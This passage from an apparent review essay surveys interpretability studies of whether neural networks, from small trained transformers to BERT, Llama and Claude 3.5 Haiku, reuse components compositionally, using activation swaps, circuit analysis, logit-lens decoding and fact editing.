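A researcher who trains a network from scratch can choose which combinations to withhold and be sure that the network was never trained on them. Because she also writes the rules that produce the correct answers, she can specify beforehand which intermediate results a compositional network should compute, and then look for them inside the network.

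Some researchers test whether a network's skills are separable, meaning that removing the part responsible for one skill leaves another intact. Others test whether a component is reused, meaning that it does the same job in many combinations. Davies's causal common factor requires reuse, which separability doesn't guarantee. For example, a network could have separable parts for "dax twice" and "flug twice" but no part for "twice".

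### Relations between phrases in BERT

In the 2021 paper that introduced the three-number adder, Geiger and colleagues also applied their method to a difficult language task. The network has to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program builds the sentences from templates and works out each answer on a tree, which is the high-level model. The program compares matching words, then combines the results into relations between phrases (such as "stale bread" and "bread") and finally between the whole sentences.

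In the hardest version of the task, the training set has just enough examples for a simple symbolic program to work out every test answer, so missing information cannot explain a network's mistakes. A BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence in both directions, got 99.4% of the training items right but only 46.3% of the test items. BERT, pretrained on ordinary text and then trained on this task, got 88.5% of the test items right, compared with about 49% without pretraining. The researchers had no control over the pretraining text, but it is unlikely to have supplied the answers, since ordinary text doesn't come with labels for entailment.

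In an example swap, the base pair is "every baker eats some bread" and "every baker eats some stale bread". The answer is "neither", because the bread may be fresh. The objects in the source pair are "old book" and "book", so the more specific phrase comes first. If a site in the network represents the relation between the two object phrases, copying its activity from the source to the base should change the base answer to "entails", as if "stale bread" had come first.

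For each type of phrase in the tree, Geiger and colleagues ran such swaps on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly. They expected no site to work for every pair, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. For almost every type of phrase, the best site in BERT worked for a substantial group, while the groups for the BiLSTM were much smaller. Probes detected the relation between object phrases at nearly every site tested, but swaps worked well at only a few.

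These results count against the idea that BERT simply matched whole sentence pairs to stored ones, at least for the examples in those groups. But the test was easy to pass, because the researchers picked each group after seeing the results, and a group needed only one pair for which the swap should change the answer. A site that held the words "old book" and "book" side by side could also pass, and a later check found this kind of site in the BERT model that compared words such as "taxi" and "car". Because each type of phrase had its own test, the results also don't show that BERT computed the whole tree for any one example. A follow-up, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), describes BERT's representation of these relations as partial and proposes training BERT to represent them fully, in the hope that it would then solve the task perfectly.

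### Removing one skill and sparing another

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, tested separability with an odd-one-out task. The network receives four items and has to pick the one that breaks a rule the other three follow. Each rule combines two conditions. In one picture version, a shape must be inside another shape and touching it. In one language version, a sentence must have a singular subject and a singular verb, which excludes "the picture by the ministers interest people", whose verb is plural.

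A network could solve this task with a single template for "inside and touching", without being able to check either condition alone. To find out, the researchers froze the trained weights and searched for a small set of them that could check one condition, such as "inside". They then ran two tests:

- They used the chosen weights alone. If the network has a part for "inside", these weights should do better on items where "inside" decides the answer than on items where "touching" does.
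- They removed the chosen weights and used the rest. The damaged network should now do better on items where "touching" decides the answer.

A network with only the combined template should do equally well on both kinds of item in each test.

Lepori and colleagues applied these tests to two image networks and a small, four-layer version of BERT. Most of the results pointed to separable parts, but there were exceptions. In a task that combined whether shapes touched with how many there were, one of the image networks seemed to have a compact part for touching, while its ability to count seemed more spread out. Because such a search can succeed to some extent even in an untrained network, they also ran the procedure on networks with random weights. Three sets of results from the trained networks did not differ significantly from the results for the random ones.

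Pretraining made separable parts more common in the language tasks but not in the picture tasks. This fits the finding that pretraining helped BERT on the sentence pairs, but neither experiment shows that separable parts caused better generalisation. Lepori and colleagues did not withhold any combination of the two conditions, and they leave the link with compositional generalisation to future work.

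A network's parts can be separable without being reusable. Lepori and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Csordás and colleagues found a subnetwork for one portion of the SCAN commands and tried it on others. The subnetwork often failed on them, as one would expect of the patchwork network described earlier.

### Circuits that overlap

If a network reuses its components, the circuits for related tasks should share some of them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for such sharing in a transformer with about 58 million weights. It has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They trained it on ten operations on strings of symbols, from a dataset that Hupkes and colleagues had designed to test composition. Six of the operations act on a single string:

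| Operation | Result for "A B C D" |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

For each operation, the researchers searched for a small set of neurons that could reproduce the network's answers with all other neurons fixed at their average values. They first tested the search on transformers they had built from short programs, so they knew the correct circuits, and it recovered every neuron in those circuits.

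The circuit for copying is the smallest, and most of it lies inside the other circuits. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap can also copy, and the repeat circuit does so correctly 90% of the time. This suggests that the network has some shared mechanism for copying instead of ten unrelated mechanisms. The copying circuit cannot do the other tasks, even though repeating a string only requires copying it twice. When the input specifies a swap, the copying circuit mostly copies instead.

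Overlap between circuits is weaker evidence by itself. Most pairs of circuits share 20–30% of their combined neurons. The largest circuit uses 39% of the network's neurons, and two random sets of that size would share about 24%, so for large circuits an overlap in this range may be due to chance. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift share 36–42%, clearly more than chance would produce. Yet each performs poorly on the others' tasks, so two operations can evidently use many of the same neurons in different ways.

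Mondorf and colleagues also joined circuits. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can echo, but the two combined get 78% of echo tasks right. The swap and reverse circuits combined get 33% of shift tasks right. A simpler explanation than the network building new skills from old ones is that joining two circuits restores more of the full network, which can already echo. A fair comparison would be the repeat circuit plus an equal number of other neurons chosen at random. Joined circuits also get worse at some tasks that one of them could do alone. For example, the reverse circuit gets 96% of reversals right alone, but only 45% when joined to the swap circuit.

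### One adder for two kinds of sum

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found a component that performs the same function for different kinds of input. They trained a small transformer on sums such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", where the answer is 36. Either number in a sum can be written as a numeral or as a variable, and addition is modulo 59.

There are 3,481 ordered pairs of numbers, and the researchers withheld about 30% of them from training in every form. If they withheld 1 + 3, the training data also excluded "c = 1, c + 3" and "c = 3, 1 + c". They also kept certain variables out of certain places in the sum. The trained network correctly answered 99.4% of sums with withheld pairs and 99.6% of sums with variables in new places, which it could not have done from a stored list of training sums.

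The transformer has two layers with one attention head each, and a single feedforward layer at the end. It handles "b + 19" as follows:

1. In the first layer, the number 17 picks up information about the variable before it, "b". The equals sign at the end of the sum picks up information about the two items to be added.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to 17, because the information about "b" matches, and to 19. It adds together the lists of numbers that represent them.
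3. The feedforward layer converts the result into a representation of the answer, 36.

If the network reuses its adder, the last step should receive the same input whether 17 appears directly or through "b". Exoo and colleagues compared the activity just before the feedforward layer and found it very similar when two sequences contained the same underlying sum, and much less similar otherwise. They then isolated the part of the network that adds and gave it all 3,481 pairs directly. It got 99.94% right. Because they tested every pair, they did not have to estimate the adder's accuracy over this range from a sample.

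The network has only one feedforward layer, however, so both kinds of sum have to pass through it, and this alone is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. The layer could still have used some neurons for direct numbers and others for variables, although the similarity of its inputs makes this unlikely. The researchers relied on comparisons of these inputs and on the isolated adder. They did not swap activity between the two kinds of sum, which would have been a more direct test.

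The course of training also suggests that the network learned two skills separately and then joined them. It learned to add direct numbers in about the first 5,000 training steps. Its accuracy on sums with variables then jumped, just as the first layer began to attend to the variables. It took about 10,000 more steps to learn to handle one of the variables in a position where it had never appeared during training. When the researchers varied the share of number pairs included in training, the network had to see about a quarter of them before it could add the rest.

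Changing only the inputs cannot give this kind of evidence. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes another small transformer, which had to apply two logical or shifting operations in a row. The experimenters withheld one of the 49 pairs of operations and substituted selected inputs, and the answers changed as they should if the network had learned which inputs determine which operation. This is good evidence about what the network computes, but, like a swap at the embedding layer, it doesn't show how the network computes it.

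### A circuit that reads a rule from an example

Exoo and colleagues' network stores addition as a fixed skill in its weights. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a network that has to infer a new rule in each episode, in the style of Lake and Baroni's invented languages. In one episode, A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and the worked example "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The function word S gives the colour of the last word, then that of the first word, then that of the last word again, so the correct answer to "A S B" is blue, red, blue.

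The network is an encoder-decoder transformer with two layers in each half and eight attention heads in each block of attention. After 10,000 training episodes, it got 94% of 2,000 new episodes right. Tang and colleagues describe its method in three steps:

1. **Unbind.** The network marks each colour in the worked example with the position of its word. Pink gets position 3, since D is the third word in "B S D", and blue gets position 1. The example now amounts to the pattern 3, 1, 3.
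2. **Rebind.** It marks the colours again with the positions of their words in the question. In "A S B", red gets position 1 and blue gets position 3.
3. **Produce.** It goes through the pattern 3, 1, 3 and writes the colour that has each position in the question, which gives blue, red, blue.

The researchers found the heads responsible by working backwards from the one that contributes most to the output, which usually attends to the colour the network is about to write. They ablated all but one of the earlier heads to see which could keep that head attending to the right colour. Where no single head was enough, they removed heads one at a time. They also showed that removing the key heads destroyed position information downstream.

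They then tried to steer the network by swapping the position marks of the two words during the rebinding step, so that it should treat A as the third word and B as the first. The output head shifted its attention to the other colour, as predicted, while randomly shuffling positions had no such systematic effect. But accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, so the network still gave the original right answer to most questions. Tang and colleagues attribute this to other heads that do similar work. Removing any single head makes little difference to accuracy, so a simple ablation test would have missed the mechanism.

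This is evidence of reuse, because the same heads handle whatever colours and functions an episode contains. The 94% accuracy on new episodes can't establish reuse, because it would look the same if the network had learned to recognise each output pattern separately. There are only 60 ways to arrange two colours in an output of length two to five, and each training episode had at least two functions, so the network had almost certainly met all or nearly all of these patterns many times. The tracing of positions from the worked example to the output is evidence against separate recognition, and so is the failure of linear probes to identify which function an episode used.

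The mechanism also has narrow limits. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the function word to the front, writing "S A B" for "A S B". They found similar heads in a second network, which had three layers in each half and handled functions of up to five words and outputs of up to 16 colours. In both networks they analysed only the attention heads, not the feedforward layers.

Willkomm and colleagues' network, which got both parts of a chain right but the whole chain wrong, belongs to the same family as Tang and colleagues' network but was tested on a harder version of the task. Both are small encoder-decoder transformers trained on episodes with invented words, but Willkomm and colleagues' network has three layers in each half and had 100,000 training episodes. Its functions can apply to strings of several words and to the outputs of other functions, whereas Tang and colleagues'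 questions apply one function to single words. The circuit therefore neither explains the failures on chains nor is contradicted by them. In both studies, putting the function word in an unfamiliar place caused serious trouble.

### Two routes in one network

A network may also use more than one method for the same sentences. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. The training data included sentences in which a phrase such as "on the table" describes a direct object ("The child broke a cup on the table"), but they withheld sentences in which it describes an indirect object ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or a subject ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

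The trained networks got almost every ordinary test sentence right, but did much worse on the withheld kinds. Kumon and Yanaka then searched each network for a subset of weights that would do better, and found one:

| Task | Withheld kind of sentence | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Phrase describes the indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Formulas | Phrase describes the indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
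| Translation | Phrase describes the subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Formulas | Phrase describes the subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The right-hand column shows that the network already contained the weights needed for most of the right answers about indirect objects, even though it failed on new combinations. It doesn't show what the network had learned without help, because the researchers used some of the withheld sentences to choose which weights to keep in the smaller network. Choosing weights this way is a kind of training, even though it doesn't change their values.

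To find out how the subnetworks reached their answers, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from them, one layer after another. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced accuracy on the withheld sentences almost to zero, so the subnetworks depend on grammar. Accuracy fell much less when the researchers erased only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects. They reasoned that a compositional solution would need this information and fail completely without it, so the subnetworks must also have another way of getting the sentences right.

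The checks on the erasure were careful. Probes could almost never recover the erased information, and the whole network's accuracy at translating single words, which needs no grammar, fell only from 90.1% to 88.8%. The inference from the narrower erasure is more open to doubt. A network might represent "this phrase describes that noun" in the same way whatever the noun's role in the sentence. Removing information specific to indirect objects could then leave much of that shared representation intact. Such a network would be more compositional than one that needed separate information for each role.

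By contrast, erasing the information about phrases that describe subjects reduced accuracy nearly as much as erasing everything, so the right answers for subjects did depend on it. Erasing the information about phrases that describe direct objects improved accuracy, particularly for formulas. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the subnetwork had overfitted to the direct objects in its training sentences.

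As in COGS, nothing in the training data indicated that these phrases could describe anything but direct objects. To provide a hint, the researchers added sentences in which relative clauses describe direct and indirect objects. The whole network's accuracy on withheld indirect objects rose by about 40 percentage points in both tasks. When the researchers erased the information about phrases that describe indirect objects, most of the improvement disappeared. The added sentences seem to have strengthened the route that uses grammar.

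The order of learning supports the same conclusion. In the translation task, the subnetwork's accuracy after erasure hardly changed after the first 200 of 500 rounds of training, while its full accuracy kept rising. The network apparently learned a shortcut early and a more grammatical method gradually, and kept both. Unlike the mixed speaker in Evans's language, who used only one method for any given sentence, the network seems to use both for the same kind of sentence, which makes them harder to tell apart.

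### Reused, separable or mixed

The experiments support different conclusions partly because they tested different things:

| Experiment | What was new in the test | Main evidence from inside | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | Sentence pairs beyond a minimal training set | Swaps of activity | Partial match with the tree |
| Lepori and colleagues | No withheld combination of conditions | Removal of a subnetwork | Separable parts, with exceptions |
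| Mondorf and colleagues | No withheld combination of operations for the circuits | Isolated and joined circuits | Some sharing, especially of copying |
| Exoo and colleagues | Pairs of numbers, places of variables | Matching activity, isolated adder | Reused component |
| Tang and colleagues | Meanings of words and functions | Ablation and exchange of positions | Reused mechanism with backups |
| Kumon and Yanaka | Grammatical role of a described noun | Erasure of grammatical information | Mixture of routes |

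The two clear cases of reuse come from very small networks. Exoo and colleagues' network has one attention head per layer and a single feedforward layer, which leaves little room for a second method. Tang and colleagues' network has more heads, and its backups kept most answers unchanged when the researchers interfered with the main route. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to properly test the effect of size. But *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a study of two-step reasoning in a small transformer trained on artificial data, warns that mechanisms for composition may be more distributed in larger models and their stages harder to identify.

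## Evidence from large pretrained language models

Researchers usually can't be sure that a test item is new to a large language model, but they can still study how the model answers a question that combines two facts. To give the birth year of a book's author, for example, a model could first identify the author and then recall that person's birth year, or it could go straight from the title to the year without representing the author.

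### Knowing both steps but missing the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, wrote such tasks as g(f(x)), where x is the input, f is the first step and g is the second. They built 18 tasks, including these:

| Input, x | After the first step, f(x) | After the second step, g(f(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| bogus | authentic (its opposite) | auténtico (in Spanish) |
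| Mount Rainier National Park | United States (its country) | Washington, D.C. (the capital) |
| *Cape Fear* | Martin Scorsese (its director) | 1942 (his birth year) |
| 922 | 1022 (add 100) | 2044 (double it) |

Each prompt contained ten solved examples and then a new input. The researchers tested the two steps separately and then the whole task. The compositionality gap is their term for how often a model got the whole task wrong on items where it got both steps right. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task.

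They also compared models of different sizes and types, all from 2024 or 2025, on four of the tasks. Some were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

| Comparison | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion weights | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% to 31% |
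| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% to 18% |

A system that always combined its two pieces of knowledge would have no gap. But some of these failures may have come from misreading the task rather than from failing to combine facts. A model could know both facts and still not realise from ten titles paired with ten years that the years are authors' birth years. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the Llama model with 70 billion weights came much closer to closing it, though a clear gap remained overall.

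### Looking for the middle step

Khandelwal and Pavlick used a decoding method called the logit lens to see how Llama 3 reached its correct answers. A transformer scores possible next tokens after its last layer, and the logit lens applies the same operation to earlier layers to show which tokens score highest there. If "authentic" ranks near the top in a middle layer while the model is turning "bogus" into "auténtico", that is a sign of the first step, finding the antonym.

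The researchers scored each trace by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place and 1/2 for second. They included only items where the 3-billion-parameter model got every step and the whole task right. Twelve tasks had enough of these items to analyse.

The results differed sharply between tasks. When the model had to give the Spanish for an English word's opposite, the English opposite showed up clearly before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens showed no sign of the director. Two arithmetic tasks that differed only in whether the model had to add 10 or 100 also gave different results. Most individual items fell at one extreme or the other, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the model has two ways of doing these tasks, a compositional one that computes f(x) along the way and a direct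 one that leaves no detectable trace of f(x).

The two ways were similarly accurate. Differences in the strength of the trace accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. The middle step also often appeared when the final answer was wrong, so if we found the director's name inside a model, we could not conclude that it was about to give the right year.

The arrangement of the model's embeddings was a better guide to which method it used. For each task, the researchers looked for a single vector that, when added to the embedding of any input, would give approximately the vector the model uses to score the right answer, much as adding a vector to the word embedding for "king" can give "queen". The better this worked on held-out items, the weaker the trace of the middle step. The fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in this model, and for about two-thirds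 on average across the five models examined. With a different decoding method, the figure for this model fell to 30%.

The correlation is based on a dozen tasks, and some of it could have a simpler explanation. Most film directors were born in the twentieth century, and the model may represent those years with similar vectors. A shift that ended near one of these vectors would then end near all of them, regardless of how the model stored facts about directors.

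The direct method could also use a general rule rather than a lookup table. If one shift takes many films to the right years, that shift is a shared rule for the whole relation "birth year of the director", and it could work for a film the model had never paired with a year. But the rule has no separable part for "director", so it would not help the model find the director's birthplace. In Davies's terms, the model would be causally systematic relative to the combined relation but not to its two parts. Khandelwal and Pavlick similarly expect separate steps to be more useful for unseen combinations, but they did not test this.

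### What decoding leaves open

The logit lens detects information only in the form that the model uses to choose its output. It would miss Scorsese if the model represented him in some other form that later layers can read. The absence of a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped the middle step. A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. For example, researchers erased phrase boundaries from BERT without harming its predictions.

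Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore ran interchange interventions between tasks with the same first step and different second steps. Suppose the model is finding the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus" in one run and the German for the opposite of "philosophical" in another. They would copy the activations from the place in the German run where "practical" is most visible into the Spanish run. If those activations carry only the result of the first step, the Spanish run should now favour the Spanish word for "practical".

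Over many such pairs, the score of that predicted word rose by 0.20 on average, and the score of the original answer fell by 0.95. But the score of the German word for "practical" rose by 0.24, slightly more than the predicted word's. The copied activity must also have carried information about German, either the finished answer or the instruction to translate into German.

The effects were smaller for tasks about products and the companies that make them. Copying activity from the "add 10" task into the "add 100" task mostly transferred the finished answer. The swaps had more effect on items with a visible middle step than on items without one, which supports the division into two methods. However, a modest average change in scores is much weaker evidence than a swap that makes the model give the predicted answer.

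### Swapping Texas for California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a swap that did change the answer. The study used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Because the model's representations are distributed, the researchers trained a replacement model to imitate its feedforward layers. The replacement has 30 million features. Most are inactive at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows which features were active and how much each contributed to other features and to the answer.

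In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. Both the Texas features and the capital-naming features then activate features that favour "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path, so the model seems to use both a two-step method and a shortcut for the same sentence.

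A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed the features for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

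Neither prompt contains the word "Texas" or "California", so this swap, unlike one at the embedding layer, cannot be equivalent to typing a different word. It changes the state that the model computed from the city, and the rest of the model uses the new state as it used the old one. The second step may still be a lookup in a stored list of states and capitals, but this is no objection, because anyone who knows the capitals must have memorised them. In some cases, replacing Texas with places that are not US states took a stronger intervention, which may mean that those places fit less naturally into the same mechanism.

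We can't tell from this case how common such mechanisms are. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. According to a later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where this work appeared, graphs of this type omit the computations in the attention layers. The Dallas graph therefore doesn't explain how the model attended to the right words.

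There is some evidence of the same kind for intermediate steps that a model must infer from examples. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that a model identified a hidden concept linking the inputs to the answers and then composed the steps one by one.

### Composing in writing

Everything in the Dallas example happens before the model produces a word. A model that can write down its intermediate results has an easier task because it can read them back. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) tested five models under these conditions in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*.

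Each prompt described six people and listed who was whose friend, enemy, parent or child. It then gave a question with a step-by-step solution, followed by a new question, such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Amber?", which the models had to answer step by step in the same format. Since the relationships were invented, no model could have stored the answer during training. In another version of the task, the models had to write a formula for the phrase, such as friend(parent(amber)), instead of naming the person.

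The models named the right person 79.8% of the time and wrote the right formula 95.0% of the time. The 32 people in the study showed the opposite pattern, scoring 82.8% on naming and 71.1% on formulas. People saw only phrases with two relations, while the models also saw longer ones, but the contrast held on the two-relation phrases alone.

The formulas are weaker evidence of composition than they look. When the question uses English words, a model can produce the formula just by reordering those words and adding brackets, but to name the person it has to follow the relations from one individual to the next. When the researchers used arbitrary letters for the people and relations, which gave the models more to look up, their accuracy at naming the person fell to 66.1%.

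Accuracy declined with length at about the rate expected of a system that takes one step at a time and occasionally makes a mistake. Averaged over all the models and versions of the task, accuracy was 93.0% for two relations. If each relation carries the same independent risk of a mistake, the success rate per relation is about 96.4%, which predicts 83.4% accuracy for five relations. The observed accuracy was 82.4%. By contrast, Willkomm and colleagues' small transformer got much worse on long commands than independent mistakes would explain.

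Averages over different models can hide different patterns, so this is only a rough check. It also tests the models together with the text they write. Once a model has written that Amber's parent is Bryan, it only has to answer a one-step question about Bryan, so it could do well here even if it could never combine two relations internally. Writing out intermediate steps may also be why reasoning models had smaller gaps on Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks. Evelo and colleagues leave internal mechanisms to future work.

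### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Swapping states affects one answer, whereas Davies's revision test requires a lasting change in every sentence that contains the revised word. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues reported an experiment similar to Davies's test, in which they changed single facts in early language models such as GPT-J. Budding describes the experiment and argues that it bears on tacit knowledge.

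Meng and colleagues first used a method called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris:

1. Corrupt the model's activations so that it no longer gives the right city.
2. Restore the original activations one part at a time.
3. Note which parts bring the right answer back.

Feedforward layers in the middle of the network mattered most. Meng and colleagues suggest that these layers work like a set of keys and values, in which the pattern for "Eiffel Tower" is a key that retrieves what the model has stored about the tower. They then calculated a change to one layer's weights that would make the same key retrieve a different city.

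The researchers tested each edit by checking whether the model still gave the new city when they reworded the question, and whether its answers about unrelated things stayed the same. Budding reports that the edits did well on both measures, though not perfectly. In one example, the researchers edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and it then stated that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

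Budding takes the fact that one edit changed the answers to many differently worded prompts as preliminary evidence that the edited layer contains a kind of causal common factor. She accepts the results as support for tacit knowledge partly because she requires only that inputs with similar meanings have similar representations, a weaker requirement than Davies's.

She also cautions that some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases or changed unrelated answers. This could mean that the edits missed the common factor, or that common factors have no sharp boundaries in a network with distributed representations. A fact may also be spread over several layers that do similar work, in which case tracing would find only part of it.

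A further difficulty with using paraphrases to test for composition is that they express the same fact, as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" do. The equivalent finding in Evans's language would be that a speaker has one state for all the ways of saying that John is bald. A speaker with a list of a hundred sentence meanings could also have such a state. Distinguishing her from a speaker who composes would require testing sentences that say different things about John.

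The Brandenburg Gate example comes closer to what is needed, because the model had to combine the tower's new location with another fact it had stored about Berlin. Researchers could ask the edited model more questions of this type, such as which country the tower is in or what language people speak nearby. Two-step recall gives a reason to expect mixed results. If the model answers the language question by first retrieving the city, the edit should change its answer to German. If it goes directly from "Eiffel Tower" to "French", the edit might not change that answer, even though the model now gives Berlin for every question about the tower's location. A high score on paraphrases would not show which of these routes the model uses.

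Peter Hase and colleagues raised a different problem in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). According to Budding, they replicated the results of Meng and colleagues and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact. So a successful edit is poor evidence that the model originally stored the fact in the edited layer.

An edit can create the pattern that Davies's criterion looks for in a model that lacked it. All the paraphrases contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so a change that makes the model favour "Berlin" whenever it detects those words will affect every paraphrase. This would happen even if the model originally had a separate memory for each paraphrase and the edit overrode them all. The researchers would then have added the shared cause themselves. Restoring or swapping the model's own activity is less open to this objection,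 since the researcher does not design the new content.

### One rule for any words

Tests that use facts about towers and capitals depend on memory as well as composition. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, removed most of the need for memory by using strings of three arbitrary words. The third word repeats either the first (ABA), as in "lamp river lamp", or the second (ABB), as in "lamp river river". The prompt gives the model some examples of one pattern, and the model then has to complete a new string.

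Yang and colleagues had already found a circuit for this task, which has three stages:

1. **Abstraction heads** convert the words of the examples into variables, which stand for a word's role in the string and not for the word itself.
2. **Induction heads** use the pattern of variables to work out which one comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads** turn that variable back into a word.

Wessel examined this circuit in three fairly small models as the number of examples increased. Google's Gemma 2 2B completed 17% of ABA strings correctly after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. Largely the same heads contributed throughout, and their individual effects grew by up to eight times. The extra examples therefore seem to strengthen a mechanism the model already has rather than assemble a new one.

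The claim that the circuit is present before accuracy is high needs qualifying, because Wessel measured the heads' effects only on strings that the model completed correctly. This part of the study shows that when Gemma succeeds after one example, it mostly uses the same heads as it does after ten. The study provides little evidence about the strings that Gemma got wrong.

The swaps cover those strings too. Wessel recorded the circuit's activity in runs with ten examples and copied it into runs with one, which raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA strings from 17% to 88%. Copying the activity of the induction and retrieval heads into runs with no examples raised it from 1% to 56%. Without examples, the model has no information about which rule to follow, so the 1% is not really a failure. The more important result is that the model completed the same unfinished string with its first word after a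 swap from an ABA run and with its second word after a swap from an ABB run.

In most of these swaps the two runs shared some words, so the copied activity might have carried the answer and not the rule. Wessel therefore also copied the induction heads' activity from runs with completely different words, which could not contain the answer. The table gives the accuracy on ABA strings after one example:

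| Model | No swap | Swap from a run with shared words | Swap from a run with different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama, changing the words made no difference to the effect of the copied activity, as expected if the induction heads represent only the rule. In Gemma and Qwen, much of the effect remained, but the heads also seem to carry some information about the particular words. This is some of the best evidence that pretrained models reuse a component across combinations, because the copied activity has the right effect on words that were not used to produce it.

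Wessel also averaged the heads' activity over many ten-example runs to get one vector for each rule, called a function vector. Adding the ABA vector, multiplied by 25, to Gemma's activity in runs with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Ablating the retrieval heads cut this to 13%, so the vector supplies the rule and the model still needs those heads to find the word. At its original strength, the vector raised accuracy only to 2%. The model can evidently follow the stronger signal, but it may never produce one that strong by itself.

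The task is also very simple, because the answer is always a copy of one of two words. Wessel found a similar three-stage pattern in Gemma for puzzles that require changing a letter, such as "a b c becomes a b d, so what does d e f become?" The leading induction and retrieval heads were the same as before, but the abstraction heads differed. The swaps covered only the three-word strings.

### When the subject matter changes the answer

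Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 46 language models and 142 people problems about everyday situations. Unlike Wessel's strings, which had no subject matter, these problems involved familiar objects that could distract from the problem's structure.

In one problem, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The soup is not on the stove, so it should get colder. The answer should be the same for coffee or stew. Yet in a set of problems that varied only such details, 79% of people answered correctly for coffee and fewer than 1% did for stew.

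People got 71% of the main set of problems right. Two of the leading models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90% and 87%. Google's Gemma 4 12B, which got 61% right, best matched the human pattern of answers. The types of problem that were hard for people were usually hard for Gemma too. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again, so the human errors were not just lapses of attention.

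The researchers then looked for the attention heads that contributed to Gemma's answers. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed something relevant, such as replacing "north" with "south", and three that changed something irrelevant, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. They copied each head's activity from a variant into the original problem and measured how much the answer shifted. They classed a head as abstraction-sensitive if the relevant changes produced the larger shift, and as content-sensitive if the irrelevant ones did.

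Gemma had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. Ablating the most content-sensitive heads made its answers much less like people's, while ablating the most abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than ablating heads chosen at random. The results were similar for 15 models combined, where ablating content-sensitive heads also did more damage to accuracy. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models produce human-like answers by matching patterns in the content, even though they also represent the abstract structure.

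This is evidence that a model can contain a shared, abstract representation that does not account for most of its performance. A researcher who found only the abstraction-sensitive heads might have concluded that the model reasons by general rules. But layer position could also explain the difference between the ablations. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, and damage to an early layer can disturb everything after it. The random heads came from the whole network, so they do not control for this. Random heads from the same layers as the content-sensitive heads would be a fairer comparison.

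The errors also do not show that the models, or people, fail to combine word meanings, because these problems test both the ability to understand the sentences and the separate ability to draw the right conclusion from them. Someone can understand that the stew is on the table and still answer too quickly because they associate stew with stoves.

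## Distributed representations and the look-up table objection

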